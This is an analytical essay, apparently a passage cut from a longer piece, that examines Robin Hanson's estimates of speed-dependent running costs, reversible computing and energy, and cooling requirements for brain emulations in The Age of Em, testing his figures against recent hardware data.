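# Robin Hanson's estimates of energy, cooling and hardware costs for brain emulations

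## What is an em, and what does it cost to run one faster or slower?

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain. It sends the same signals that the brain would send, so it has that person's habits, skills and memories. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future society in which ems do most of the work. He treats an em partly as a piece of equipment with a running cost, which includes the computer, its energy and its cooling. How fast ems think, how closely they crowd together and what they earn all depend on this cost.

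Making an em requires three technologies: a scanner that records a brain's cells and connections in enough detail, a model of each type of brain cell that turns incoming signals into the right outgoing ones, and computers cheap enough to run billions of these models together. None of these is ready for a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, report complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to single synapses (the junctions between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Their leaflet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

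Hanson sets these obstacles aside by assuming that ems are cheap to make. He then applies standard results from physics, computer science and economics to work out what a world with ems would look like. Where a number is uncertain, he uses the most likely value or a simple one that keeps the analysis manageable. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign an em beyond a few tweaks.

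Hardware costs matter so much because ems can be copied. Anyone with blank hardware and access to an existing em can load a copy, which starts with the same memories but has its own experiences from then on. An employer can train one em for a job and copy it to get a million trained workers. Labour is then no longer scarce in the way it is now, and adding a worker costs about as much as adding a computer.

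The cost of running an em has five main parts: processors, memory to hold the state of the brain, energy, cooling, and space for the hardware. The costs of processors, energy and cooling rise with speed, because an em that thinks twice as fast performs twice as many operations an hour. The amount of memory needed stays the same, because the state of the brain takes the same amount of storage at any speed. The space needed depends mostly on the amount of hardware.

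Running an em twice as fast costs only twice as much. Its owner can buy twice as many processors and give each one half as many neurons to simulate, without running any chip faster. This works because the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons all operate at once, and each is slow by electronic standards, so one processor can simulate a great many of them in turn.

A formula makes the limits of this easier to see. Let *s* be the em's speed as a multiple of human speed, *a* the hourly cost of computing at human speed (with energy and cooling), and *m* the hourly cost of storing the mind. The em then costs about

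C(s) = a·s + m

per hour. As long as *a·s* is much larger than *m*, cost is proportional to speed, and an hour of subjective time (time as the em experiences it) costs about *a* however fast the em runs. A thousand hours of thought cost the same whether a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, has them in one hour or a human-speed em has them in six weeks. This breaks down at the top, where more processors stop helping, and at the bottom, where *m* takes over.

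### The top cheap speed

Hanson's "top cheap speed" is the highest speed at which an em's cost is still nearly proportional to its speed. In the book's chapter *Scales*, he considers it in terms of how long signals take to travel and how long a neuron takes to react.

Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second, which is 300 million times as fast as the slowest fibres and 1.25 million times as fast as the fastest. The fastest fibres set the limit because electronics has the smallest advantage over them, so an em whose hardware is the size of a brain could run about a million times faster than a human before signal delays held it back. This limit is inversely proportional to the width of the hardware. Hardware half as wide would allow twice the speed, and hardware a thousand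 times as wide, roughly the size of a large computer hall, would reduce the limit from 1.25 million to 1,250 times human speed.

A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, some 10 billion times faster. An em's speedup would be smaller, because simulating one firing takes many circuit cycles. If it takes 10,000, as Hanson supposes, each simulated firing takes 15 billionths of a second, about 1.3 million times faster than a real neuron.

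Both routes arrive near a million, but the second depends on Hanson's illustrative figure of 10,000 cycles. He supports it by noting that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles. Operation counts for existing neuron models allow a rough check. In their full *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues cite 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond for the simplest spiking neuron, and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane. Over 20 milliseconds, the simple model needs 80 to 800 operations and the detailed one needs from several thousand to more than 20,000. Synapses add many more, though hardware can process those in parallel. Ten thousand cycles therefore seems a reasonable guess if emulating a neuron requires no more detail than these models include.

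The guess also matters less at lower speeds. For a kilo-em, the 20 milliseconds shrink to 20 microseconds, so each of the 10,000 cycles can take two billionths of a second. Ordinary processors are already faster than that, and the fastest circuits are more than a thousand times faster. A kilo-em is therefore well within the physical limits on signals and switching, while a mega-em, at a million times human speed, is very close to them.

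Hanson's estimate of a million for the top cheap speed assumes that energy and cooling are cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. Otherwise, the top cheap speed will be lower. This condition is demanding because circuits lose more energy per operation the faster they switch.

### Does twice the hardware really give twice the speed?

Anyone who has programmed a large cluster will be suspicious of the claim that doubling the processors doubles the speed. The classic reason is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a task has to run one step after another, *n* processors can speed the task up by a factor of only

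1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

which never exceeds 1/*f*. When 1% of the work is serial, no number of processors will make it run more than a hundred times faster. A millionfold speedup needs a serial fraction below one in a million.

A brain is unusually well suited to parallel computing because it has no central step that holds up everything else. Only the calculation inside a single neuron remains serial. Amdahl's law therefore starts to limit the speedup only at around the point where each neuron has its own processor and adding more would not help. Beyond that, only faster circuits help, and the top cheap speed calculation already assumes them.

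Communication between processors is a harder problem. If *n* processors run an em *n* times as fast, and each must receive data from the whole brain at every step, then each of the *n* processors receives that data *n* times as often, so total traffic grows as *n*². The links between processors would soon cost more than the processors themselves. There would then be a most economical speed, and running an em faster or slower than that would be expensive.

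The best reply to this is that brain signals are slow and have to cross the space in between. If the simulated brain is divided into *n* small cubes, one per processor, each cube needs to exchange signals only with its six neighbours. The surface area of each cube shrinks by a factor of *n* to the power of two thirds while the em runs *n* times faster, so if traffic is proportional to surface area, the traffic per processor grows as the cube root of *n*. Running an em a thousand times faster then means ten times the traffic per processor, and running it a million times faster means a hundred times the traffic. Cost still rises somewhat faster than speed, but much more slowly than *n*².

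Present machines do not get this benefit. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations that update every neuron and synapse each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and they say the main constraint is moving data between chips and to and from memory. For a kilo-em, each step lasts 100 billionths of a second. An electronic signal travels 15 metres in that time, so a hall full of graphics chips that must all synchronise at every step could not run even a kilo-em. For a mega-em, the distance is 1.5 centimetres.

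Hanson, though, has in mind highly parallel hardware designed only for emulation. The nearest thing today is neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate neurons directly and compute only when a neuron fires. Intel's Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in the same researchers' survey has 523 million synapses for about 120,000 neurons, or more than 4,000 per neuron. So the largest purpose-built system has far fewer connections per neuron than mouse cortex, and the objection is about connections. Near-proportional cost seems plausible up to about a thousand times human speed on compact, dedicated hardware, but at a million times it seems to be conjecture.

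### The base speed

Hanson calls the other end of the range the base speed. Shortly before finishing the book, he asked Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, how much memory and computing a brain needs. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* why he wanted these numbers. An em that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing hardware but the same memory, so slowing an em down saves money until memory becomes the main cost, and saves very little after that. In the formula above, the base speed is *m*/*a*, where storing the mind costs as much as running it. Halving the speed from there cuts the total cost by only a quarter.

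Hanson used 2015 cost ratios to estimate that the base speed is between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. An em at the middle estimate that had been running since the Big Bang would have experienced a little over a year. Hanson's blog post *The Ghosts Of Em* compares such slow ems to ghosts because one can talk to them with some trouble but mostly has no reason to.

Hanson's range is based on published prices. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives $0.007 to $0.07 an hour for storing the contents of a brain, assuming they take up 10 to 100 terabytes. For computing, it gives $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour, because estimates of the brain's processing run from about 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ operations per second. Dividing the lowest storage price by the highest computing price gives 10⁻¹⁴, the lower end of Hanson's range.

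The upper end, 10⁻⁶, is harder to reproduce. Dividing the highest storage cost by the lowest computing cost gives 0.035, about one thirtieth of human speed and tens of thousands of times higher than 10⁻⁶. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* comes closer by comparing the cost of storage with the cost of matching the brain's internal communication, $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It gets a ratio between one twenty-millionth and one seventy-thousandth, and 10⁻⁶ is near the middle of that range. So 10⁻⁶ is a sensible value for the base speed but too low as an upper limit.

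This affects the width of the proportional range. Hanson's post takes a million as the top cheap speed and gives the width as at least a factor of a trillion and perhaps "a billion trillion". A trillion is right for a base speed of 10⁻⁶, because 10⁶ divided by 10⁻⁶ is 10¹². For a base speed of 10⁻¹⁴ the factor is 10²⁰, so "a billion trillion" (10²¹) is ten times too large. "At least" is also too strong, since a base speed of one thirtieth would give a factor of only about 30 million.

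The estimate also assumes that the price ratio of computing to memory will stay roughly constant. Hanson's post reports little change in it over four decades. AI Impacts reports that the price of computing has fallen tenfold about every four years and the price of storage about every 4.6 years, with storage prices nearly flat from 2011 to 2015. If the long-run rates continued for forty years, the base speed would rise about twentyfold. The ratio of computing to memory has shifted further in supercomputers. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in the United States today, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. These figures are quantities, not prices, but they also suggest that memory is becoming the more expensive part of a machine and that the base speed is rising.

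A reader of Hanson's post complained that guesses with a margin of error of a million are closer to philosophy than to science or economics, and asked whether anyone could do anything further with such a number. Hanson replied by asking whether the reader recognised nothing between high accuracy and none at all. The reader's test is a good one, and the margin is in fact a hundred million, but Hanson has the better argument. The book mainly needs the base speed to be low enough that an em who can no longer afford to run fast can go on existing for almost nothing. That holds whether the base speed is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁴ of human speed. At one thirtieth of human speed, it would not hold for an em already running at human speed, who could cut its costs by at most a factor of about 30 by slowing down.

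### What a human brain would need on present hardware

Ten years on, the amount of computing needed is still the least certain of these estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues work out two cases themselves. The simpler one uses minimal spiking neurons, while the other gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. They estimate that a human-scale emulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes).

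Neither case includes the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so an em of this kind could not form new memories and would not be useful as an employee for long. A working em would need more than either case includes.

El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and has 5.4 petabytes of memory, which is more than enough memory for one em at human speed but only about a sixth of the computing power. Six such machines would cost $3.6 billion at Zanichelli and colleagues' typical supercomputer price of $600 million. Spread over five years, that is about $80,000 an hour for a single em, before energy and cooling. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because the emulation figure assumes less precise arithmetic than supercomputer ratings do, and machines built for AI do such arithmetic more cheaply. Even so, the hardware cost remains very far above a human wage.

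The same requirement gives a narrower estimate of the base speed. At AI Impacts' 2015 prices, 10¹⁹ operations per second cost about $700,000 an hour, and 1 to 3 petabytes of disk cost $0.70 to $2 an hour. Disk therefore costs one to three millionths as much as computing, which puts the base speed at the top of Hanson's range. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal reaches it could cut the computing by a couple of orders of magnitude, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The mind would still need as much memory, so the base speed would be nearer one ten-thousandth of human speed. If the upper limit of a million times human speed is right, the proportional range would then span a factor of about ten billion.

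## Why would fast ems need reversible computers, and why would half the budget go on energy and cooling?

In the formula C(s) = a·s + m, *a* covers processors, energy and cooling. How it divides among them depends on the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Under this limit, erasing one bit of information turns at least kT ln 2 of energy into heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

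Hanson explained the reason in *Reversible Agents* (1992), more than two decades before the book. The known laws of physics are very nearly one-to-one, which means that different starting states lead to different later states. An ordinary AND gate is not one-to-one, because it turns four possible pairs of inputs into two possible outputs. If the output is 0, any of three pairs could have produced it. The information about which pair it was must end up elsewhere, in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat.

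A reversible computer avoids this loss by keeping enough information to work backwards. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT devised logic gates for this in the early 1980s, as Works in Progress recounts. The inputs of such a gate can always be worked out from its outputs. The leftover information would soon fill the memory, so the computer runs earlier steps in reverse to return the memory to its blank starting state without erasing anything.

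Besides erasure, voltage changes in wires produce heat, and faster changes produce more (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Adiabatic operation means changing the voltages gradually, so that a gate running at half the speed loses half as much energy per operation. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the chip company Vaire Computing, proved in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must give off some heat, and that the minimum corresponds to adiabatic operation. Hanson's assumption about speed and heat therefore has a general physical basis, although real circuits have other losses.

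### When would computers have to become reversible?

In *Slowing Computer Gains* (2013), Hanson forecast that the energy used per gate operation would fall to the Landauer limit around 2035. After that, only reversible designs could reduce it further. In his 1992 paper, he had expected it to reach the limit by 2015, because it had been falling tenfold every five years for decades.

Silicon transistors still use about 10,000 times the minimum energy per operation, according to *Zeptojoule Computing* (2026), an MIT doctoral thesis. At the rate in Hanson's 1992 paper, closing that gap would take another twenty years, until about 2046. The projected date for reaching the minimum was 23 years away in 1992 and still 22 years away in 2013. To reach the minimum by 2035, energy per operation would have to fall tenfold about every two and a quarter years.

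The economic case for reversible ems does not depend on the 2035 date, because reversible computing could become worthwhile sooner. Each time a conventional chip switches, it loses the energy that charged its wires as heat, and this is far more than kT ln 2. Charles Bennett, the physicist who worked out how to undo intermediate steps efficiently, lists recovering some of this energy among the practical reasons to study reversible computing. Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible circuits since the 1990s, expects conventional chips to stop improving within about a decade and nearly all digital computing to be reversible within two.

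### Why the two halves are equal

Hanson gives the argument for equal spending in *A Future Of Pipes* (2013). Suppose someone runs *N* processors at speed *s*. Each costs *p* an hour for the hardware and the space it takes up, and *q* an hour for energy and cooling when it runs at speed 1. The amount of computing done is V = N·s. A processor running twice as fast performs twice as many operations and loses twice as much energy on each, so its energy bill grows as s². The total cost is

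C = p·N + q·N·s²

and dividing by *V* gives the cost per operation:

C/V = p/s + q·s

The hardware term, p/s, is large at low speed because each operation occupies a processor for a long time, while the energy and cooling term, qs, dominates at high speed. Their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at s = √(p/q). Each term is then √(pq), so half the budget goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling. The total is 2√(pq), which Hanson's post mislabels as C/s.

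If *p* is 100 and *q* is 1, the best speed is 10 and an operation costs 10 + 10 = 20. If the price of processors falls to 25, the best speed drops to 5 and the cost to 5 + 5 = 10. Processors are four times cheaper but computing is only twice as cheap, because the owner spends part of the saving on more processors and runs them more slowly. This is why Hanson expects, in *The Age of Em*, that the cost per operation will fall only about half as fast once computers are reversible.

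That prediction assumes *q* stays the same. Hanson points out that energy and cooling have become cheaper much more slowly than hardware. But *q* also depends on how much energy a circuit loses at a given speed, and better circuits would lower it. If *p* and *q* both fell to a quarter, so would the cost of computing. "Half as fast" is therefore closer to a pessimistic case than a central one.

The equal split also depends on energy per operation rising in proportion to speed. If it rose with the square of speed, hardware would take two thirds of the budget. Leakage, by contrast, raises the share spent on energy and cooling. Transistors let a little current through even when they are off, so a slower operation loses more energy to leakage because it takes longer. Leakage therefore acts like extra rent. If it costs a fifth as much per hour as the processor, energy and cooling make up 58% of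 the total at the best speed.

A more radical possibility is "momentum computing", which stores information in a particle's velocity as well as its position. According to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, each operation has to finish before the particle reaches thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, so the device saves energy only if it runs fast. If engineers could build whole computers this way, they would have no reason to run them slowly, and Hanson's derivation would not apply. The derivation also doesn't apply to present-day data centres, so it can't be tested against how they split their spending between chips and energy.

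### Why cost can still be proportional to speed

An em's cost is proportional to its speed as long as it can speed up by adding processors, because each processor can stay at its cheapest speed and every operation still costs 2√(pq). Above the top cheap speed, extra processors no longer help, so each one has to run faster and its energy bill grows as s².

An em may want to speed up for an hour when it cannot rent more hardware at short notice. Hanson says that ems can vary their speed temporarily, and the added cost follows from the formula. At the cheapest speed, a subjective minute costs half a unit in hardware and half a unit in energy and cooling. At double speed, the em needs the hardware for only half as long but uses twice the energy, so the minute costs 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 units. At half speed, hardware costs 1 unit and energy and cooling cost 0.25, so the minute also costs 25% more than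 at the cheapest speed.

Larger changes in speed are much more expensive. Running four times faster or slower more than doubles the cost of a subjective minute, and a tenfold change multiplies it by five. An em can hurry to meet a deadline at little extra cost, but it would need different hardware to run much faster or slower for long.

### Undoing steps at nested time scales

The simplest way to compute reversibly is to save every intermediate step, copy out the answer at the end and then run the whole calculation backwards. This is no use for an em, which might run for years and would have to store every step until the end.

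Bennett's solution, which Hanson calls a "fractal trick", is to undo the steps in blocks. Suppose a block has four steps. The computer runs all four, keeps the last state and reverses the steps that led to the first three, which frees their memory. After four blocks, it keeps the last of the four saved states and clears the other three in the same way. It then treats these sixteen steps as a single block at the next level and repeats the process, so each level covers four times as many steps as the one below it.

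*Reversible Agents* adapts this to a machine that must keep running at a constant speed. With *n* levels, the machine has 2*n* computing units, and half of them work forwards while the other half undo earlier work. Because its memory is finite, the machine must still erase one complete saved state in every "grand period", which Hanson later calls the reversing period.

With four levels of four, the reversing period is 256 steps and the machine needs eight units. Suppose friction in each unit wastes bits equal to 0.05% of the state at every step. Together the eight units waste 0.4%, and erasing one full state every 256 steps adds another 0.4%. An ordinary machine that overwrites its state at every step erases 100%. The scheme therefore cuts the waste by a factor of more than a hundred, but it needs eight times as many computing units and has to store up to 32 copies of the state, each of which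 might take up petabytes.

Hanson also works out the best reversing period in terms of prices. Let *b* be the cost of the energy and cooling for one erased bit, and suppose that a gate running at speed 1 loses as much energy per operation as erasing *f* bits would. Then *q* equals *f·b*, and a single operation at its cheapest speed costs C₁ = 2√(p·f·b). Each doubling of the reversing period *R* adds another level of undoing, while the final erasure is spread over more steps, so the cost per step is

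C₁·log₂R + b/R

This is smallest when the reversing period is R = ln 2·√(b/(4fp)). Cheaper processors therefore lead to longer reversing periods, and *R* doubles if *p* falls to a quarter of its value. Because of the final erasure, energy and cooling take slightly more than half the budget, or 56% for a reversing period of 1,024 steps.

### What seeing and talking cost

An em also has to deal with a world it cannot run backwards. *Reversible Agents* illustrates this with a robot searching a maze for food. The robot can record every wall it touches, eat, and then retrace its path while undoing each measurement. It ends up fed, with a blank memory and no bits erased, but it doesn't know where it ate, because remembering the place would use bits.

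The search takes more energy if the walls move, because the robot can't undo its measurement of a wall that has since shifted and must use energy to erase the record. It can limit this by quickly summarizing its observations in something short and stable, such as a "dead end" mark, and undoing the detailed measurements before the walls move. Hanson thought that sensing a changing world would probably be the largest unavoidable use of energy for such machines. Achieving some goals also takes energy. A finished bridge is more orderly than its materials, and the builder can't recover the energy that went into that order without taking the bridge apart, although it can recover the energy it used on the scaffolding.

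A message from another em is like a measurement, except that the sender can help to undo it. If the sender still has a record of what it sent, the recipient can undo all the thinking that depended on the message and then "unsend" it, so neither has to erase anything. This requires both ems to have reversing periods of about the same length that start at about the same time, and to store their messages until they reverse. If a message takes longer than a reversing period to arrive, one of them has to spend energy to erase it. Hanson's ems therefore coordinate to reverse their conversations.

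Ordinary conversation, however, seems to require very little energy for erasure. The recipient can keep the message until it has undone everything that depended on it, and then only the message needs erasing. Erasing a billion bits every second takes three trillionths of a watt at the Landauer limit, and 30 billionths of a watt at 10,000 times the limit. Ems could therefore chat without synchronising anything. Synchronising would matter for much heavier traffic, such as the signals between parts of a single emulated brain.

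### Would an em use less energy than a brain?

Hanson says that an em on reversible hardware would need "far less than 20 watts" at human speed, where 20 watts is roughly what a brain uses. He argues in the book that, in the time a neuron takes to react, the brain uses enough energy to erase over a million bits per synapse. Twenty watts for 20 milliseconds is 0.4 joules, enough to erase about 1.3 × 10²⁰ bits, or roughly 1.5 million bits per synapse if 86 billion neurons have 1,000 synapses each. A synapse surely does not perform a million logical operations in that time, so most of the energy must go on something other than logic.

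Measurements of neurons support the same conclusion. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) put the energy a neuron appears to use to compute at ten million times kT ln 2 per bit, or over a billion times when they include inhibition, the signals that make a neuron less likely to fire.

Jacob Cannell disagrees that there is so much room for improvement. Cannell's LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* examines the brain as a physical computer. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* summarises its conclusion that the brain is close to the best that a practical 10-watt computer could do. Cannell argues that a reliable bit needs far more energy than the Landauer minimum, that moving signals uses most of the energy, and that a synapse performs something like an analogue multiplication, which takes much more energy than flipping a switch.

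A reply on the same forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, rejects all of this as a claim about thermodynamics, because a computer can recover most of the energy that represents a bit, even when the bit is very reliable, and moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. Cannell's figure for the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication is about 6,000 electronvolts. The reply calculates a minimum of less than 0.32 electronvolts for a digital version, nearly 20,000 times lower. Cannell answered that the claim was only about conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed to say so more carefully.

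With that qualification, the two positions are compatible, since Hanson's claim is about reversible hardware. Cannell's doubts that such hardware is practical are more relevant. Conventional circuits erase noise at every step, but reversible ones let errors build up and then have to use energy to correct them. They are also more sensitive to disturbance, and their wiring may have to be bulkier or slower. These are serious engineering problems, but none sets a minimum anywhere near 20 watts.

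Hanson shows that the brain wastes energy, but his argument doesn't account for the possibility that an emulation may need many more logical operations than the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁹ operations per second allows a rough calculation. If each operation erased only 16 bits, the reply's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication, an irreversible machine at the Landauer limit would use about half a watt. At 10,000 times the limit, it would use about 5,000 watts, as much as 250 brains, and real processors switch far more than 16 bits per multiplication. Hanson's claim is therefore physically plausible, but hardware has to become at least a few hundred times more efficient before an em can match a brain's energy use, and more efficient still before it can use "far less".

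### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

The most advanced reversible chip so far is Vaire's Ice River. It is the first to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that oscillates, reusing energy from one cycle in the next. Frank says in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that a chip needs both features to reuse a meaningful amount of energy.

In an August 2025 test, Vaire's Ice River chip used around 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. If these are ratios of conventional energy use to the chip's own, they mean savings of 44% and 29%, and the second is close to the reported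 30%. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) had reported Vaire's claim that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but the adder, the part that actually computes, fell well short of that.

Vaire kept the logic on its first chip deliberately simple. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had put more effort into the power supply and that the second chip would concentrate on competitive performance. Other groups are working on similar ideas. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) apply adiabatic operation to neural networks in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*.

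Ice River handles data at 500 megahertz, the rate a kilo-em needs if simulating one neuron firing takes 10,000 cycles. Slower chips could save much more energy. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same work with half the energy. This is Hanson's s² term, and brain emulation is parallel enough to run on many slower chips.

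Leakage limits how much energy this can save. Frank, commenting on Hacker News as mikepfrank, puts the largest possible saving at about the square root of a transistor's on/off ratio, which is the current it carries when on divided by the current it leaks when off. A ratio of a million would allow a thousandfold saving. Closing the 10,000-fold gap to the Landauer limit this way would take a ratio of 100 million. Slashdot quotes Frank as saying that adiabatic circuits in 2004 computer simulations lost only about one electronvolt per transistor per cycle. That is still more than 50 times the limit, but a tiny fraction of the loss Ice River would have to eliminate to reach it.

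Superconducting circuits are already much closer, if refrigeration is ignored. The adiabatic devices in *Zeptojoule Computing* use about 10⁻²¹ joules per operation at 5 gigahertz, which is below the room-temperature Landauer limit. But they have to run at 4 kelvin, where the limit is about 75 times lower and removing each watt of heat takes about 1,000 watts. With cooling included, an operation uses about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, some 30 times less than in present silicon but more than 300 times the room-temperature limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a similar trade-off for a superconducting memory bit. Switching the bit takes an estimated five times the limit, but refrigeration removes much of its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

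## Can a dense city of computers be cooled?

Hanson expects most ems to live in a few very large cities, because ems, like people, gain from being close together. They mostly live and work in virtual reality, so the city can be little more than stacked computers with power and cooling. The abstract of the book's chapter *Infrastructure* describes climate control as a city utility. A cover or dome may enclose much of the city to keep out dust, damp and vibration. The temperatures, pressures and chemicals inside could be toxic to humans, which would keep them out of most of the city.

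Space costs most at the centre of Hanson's city, so the centre extends higher and deeper underground than the rest. Computers there perform more operations per cubic metre, even if that makes them more expensive. Hardware higher up is lighter, so it needs less structural support. The buildings are quickly assembled from modular units and connect into a lattice, so that they resist the wind together.

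This layout produces the most heat farthest from the outside. High rents worsen the problem because they make it more economical to run fewer processors faster, and each one then gives off more heat.

### Ice in, hot water out

In *A Future Of Pipes*, Hanson argues that compact technologies such as thorium reactors and superconducting cables could one day supply the city's energy, but that a new way of removing heat is harder to imagine. He therefore expects cities to keep pushing cool fluid past the hardware, as data centres do now. The main expense is the pipes and the space they take up.

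One reader of the post suggested instead keeping the waste as random bits, sending them away, and erasing them elsewhere. This is unpromising because, according to the table *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, optical fibre removes 10¹³ bits a second through each square centimetre, while the branching plumbing proposed by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler removes heat equivalent to 3.8 × 10²⁴ bits. The only entries that remove more than the plumbing involve physically carrying away memory that stores a bit in less than the volume of an atom.

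Hanson suggests that the pipes might bring in a slurry of ice and water and take out near-boiling water. Warming a kilogram of water from 0 to 100°C absorbs about 420 kilojoules. Melting a kilogram of ice absorbs as much heat as warming a kilogram of water by 80°C, so a slurry that is one quarter ice can absorb about 20% more heat than cold water alone. Boiling the water would absorb far more. Lim (2025) reports in *Cool data* that evaporation can remove at least 10 to 20 times as much heat as warming the same volume of water. But steam takes up more than a thousand times the space of the water it came from, so evaporation suits a short path across a chip better than a pipe across a city.

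If the cooling water is heated almost to boiling, the hardware has to be that hot too. This raises the Landauer limit by about a quarter over its room-temperature value, which is tolerable, but present computers could not withstand the heat. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a temperature range of 5 to 30°C for Nvidia's DGX H100 and says that equipment wears out sooner outside its range. If water had to leave the city at 30°C, each kilogram would carry only 30% as much heat, and the pipes would need more than three times the flow. Hanson's version therefore depends on someone designing hardware that lasts at temperatures close to the boiling point of water.

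### How much heat could leave a cubic kilometre?

Neither Hanson's post nor his chapter summary gives a power density, meaning the heat produced in each cubic metre of city. A rough calculation for a cubic city one kilometre wide shows how much heat water could remove. If the inlet covers a quarter of one face and water enters at one metre per second, 250,000 cubic metres flow in every second. Warming this water from 0 to 100°C would remove about 105 terawatts of heat, or 105 kilowatts per cubic metre of city.

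That is about 10 kilowatts per square centimetre of the inlet face, the same as the table's figure for Drexler's plumbing. It is also more than five times the world's energy use, which Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts at 20 terawatts. If an em running at human speed used 20 watts, like a brain, the cube could hold five trillion of them, or five billion kilo-ems. If it used 5,000 watts, the earlier estimate for hardware 10,000 times above the Landauer limit, the cube could hold about 20 million kilo-ems.

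Existing equipment can remove this much heat from a cubic metre. Nvidia's Hopper chip gives off 86 watts per square centimetre, according to Lim, and a cold plate with liquid running through it can cool it. At that rate, 105 kilowatts would come from about 1,200 square centimetres of chip, the area of a square 35 centimetres wide. Cooling could improve further, since researchers at the University of California San Diego have removed 800 watts from half a square centimetre by letting water evaporate through a mat of glass fibres.

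No one has filled a cubic kilometre with such equipment. SemiAnalysis describes data centres that commonly need more than 30 megawatts for their computers, and the cube would produce as much heat as 3.5 million centres of that size. Cooling it with air would take far too much power. A data centre with a gigawatt of computing uses around 550 megawatts for air cooling, according to the University of Illinois' *Copper cold plates could slash data-center energy usage*. At the same ratio, the cube would need 58 terawatts for cooling, nearly three times the world's current total power use.

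### The logarithm

Taking in enough cooling water appears to get harder as a city grows. A city twice as wide in every direction produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface through which to take in water. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that a city might spread without growing taller. Its heat would then grow with its area, but the edge through which water enters would grow only with its width, so the same mismatch would remain unless the water came from above or below.

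Hanson says a branching, or "fractal", system of pipes could cool the city. Large pipes divide into smaller ones until cool fluid reaches every part of the city, and a matching set collects the hot fluid. He says that each doubling of the city's volume requires one new, larger kind of pipe, which takes up the same additional share of the volume as the last. The share of the city taken up by pipes therefore grows with the logarithm of its volume.

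Suppose the smallest pipes serve blocks one centimetre wide. The volume of such a block must double about 50 times to reach a cubic kilometre, so if pipes fill half of a city that size, each doubling adds 1% of the city's volume to their share. A city ten times as wide needs ten more doublings, which raises the share to 60%. The share would reach 100% only when the city was about 100,000 kilometres wide, several times wider than the Earth. If the share does grow with the logarithm of the city's volume, plumbing puts no practical limit on the size of a city.

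Branching itself has good support. Reis (2006), in *Constructal Theory*, reviews work begun by the engineer Adrian Bejan, who found that a tree of channels was the best way to connect a heat-producing volume to a single point. In the simplest case, resistance is lowest when half the pressure drop occurs in the fine material and half in the channel that drains it. The process then repeats for larger blocks. The same method predicts 23 levels of branching in a lung, which matches human lungs.

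But a tree only distributes the water. All of it still has to come in through the surface, and in a larger city it has to come in faster. Consider a block twice as wide, with a main pipe twice as long and twice as wide. It needs eight times the flow through four times the cross-section, so the water must move twice as fast. What this does to the pressure depends on the type of flow:

- In smooth flow, the pressure drop is proportional to speed times length divided by the square of the pipe's width. That gives 2 × 2 / 4 = 1, so each new level of pipe adds the same pressure drop as the last, and the total grows with the logarithm, as Hanson says.
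- In turbulent flow, the pressure drop is roughly proportional to the square of speed times length divided by width. That gives 4 × 2 / 2 = 4, so the drop across the largest pipes grows as the square of the city's width.

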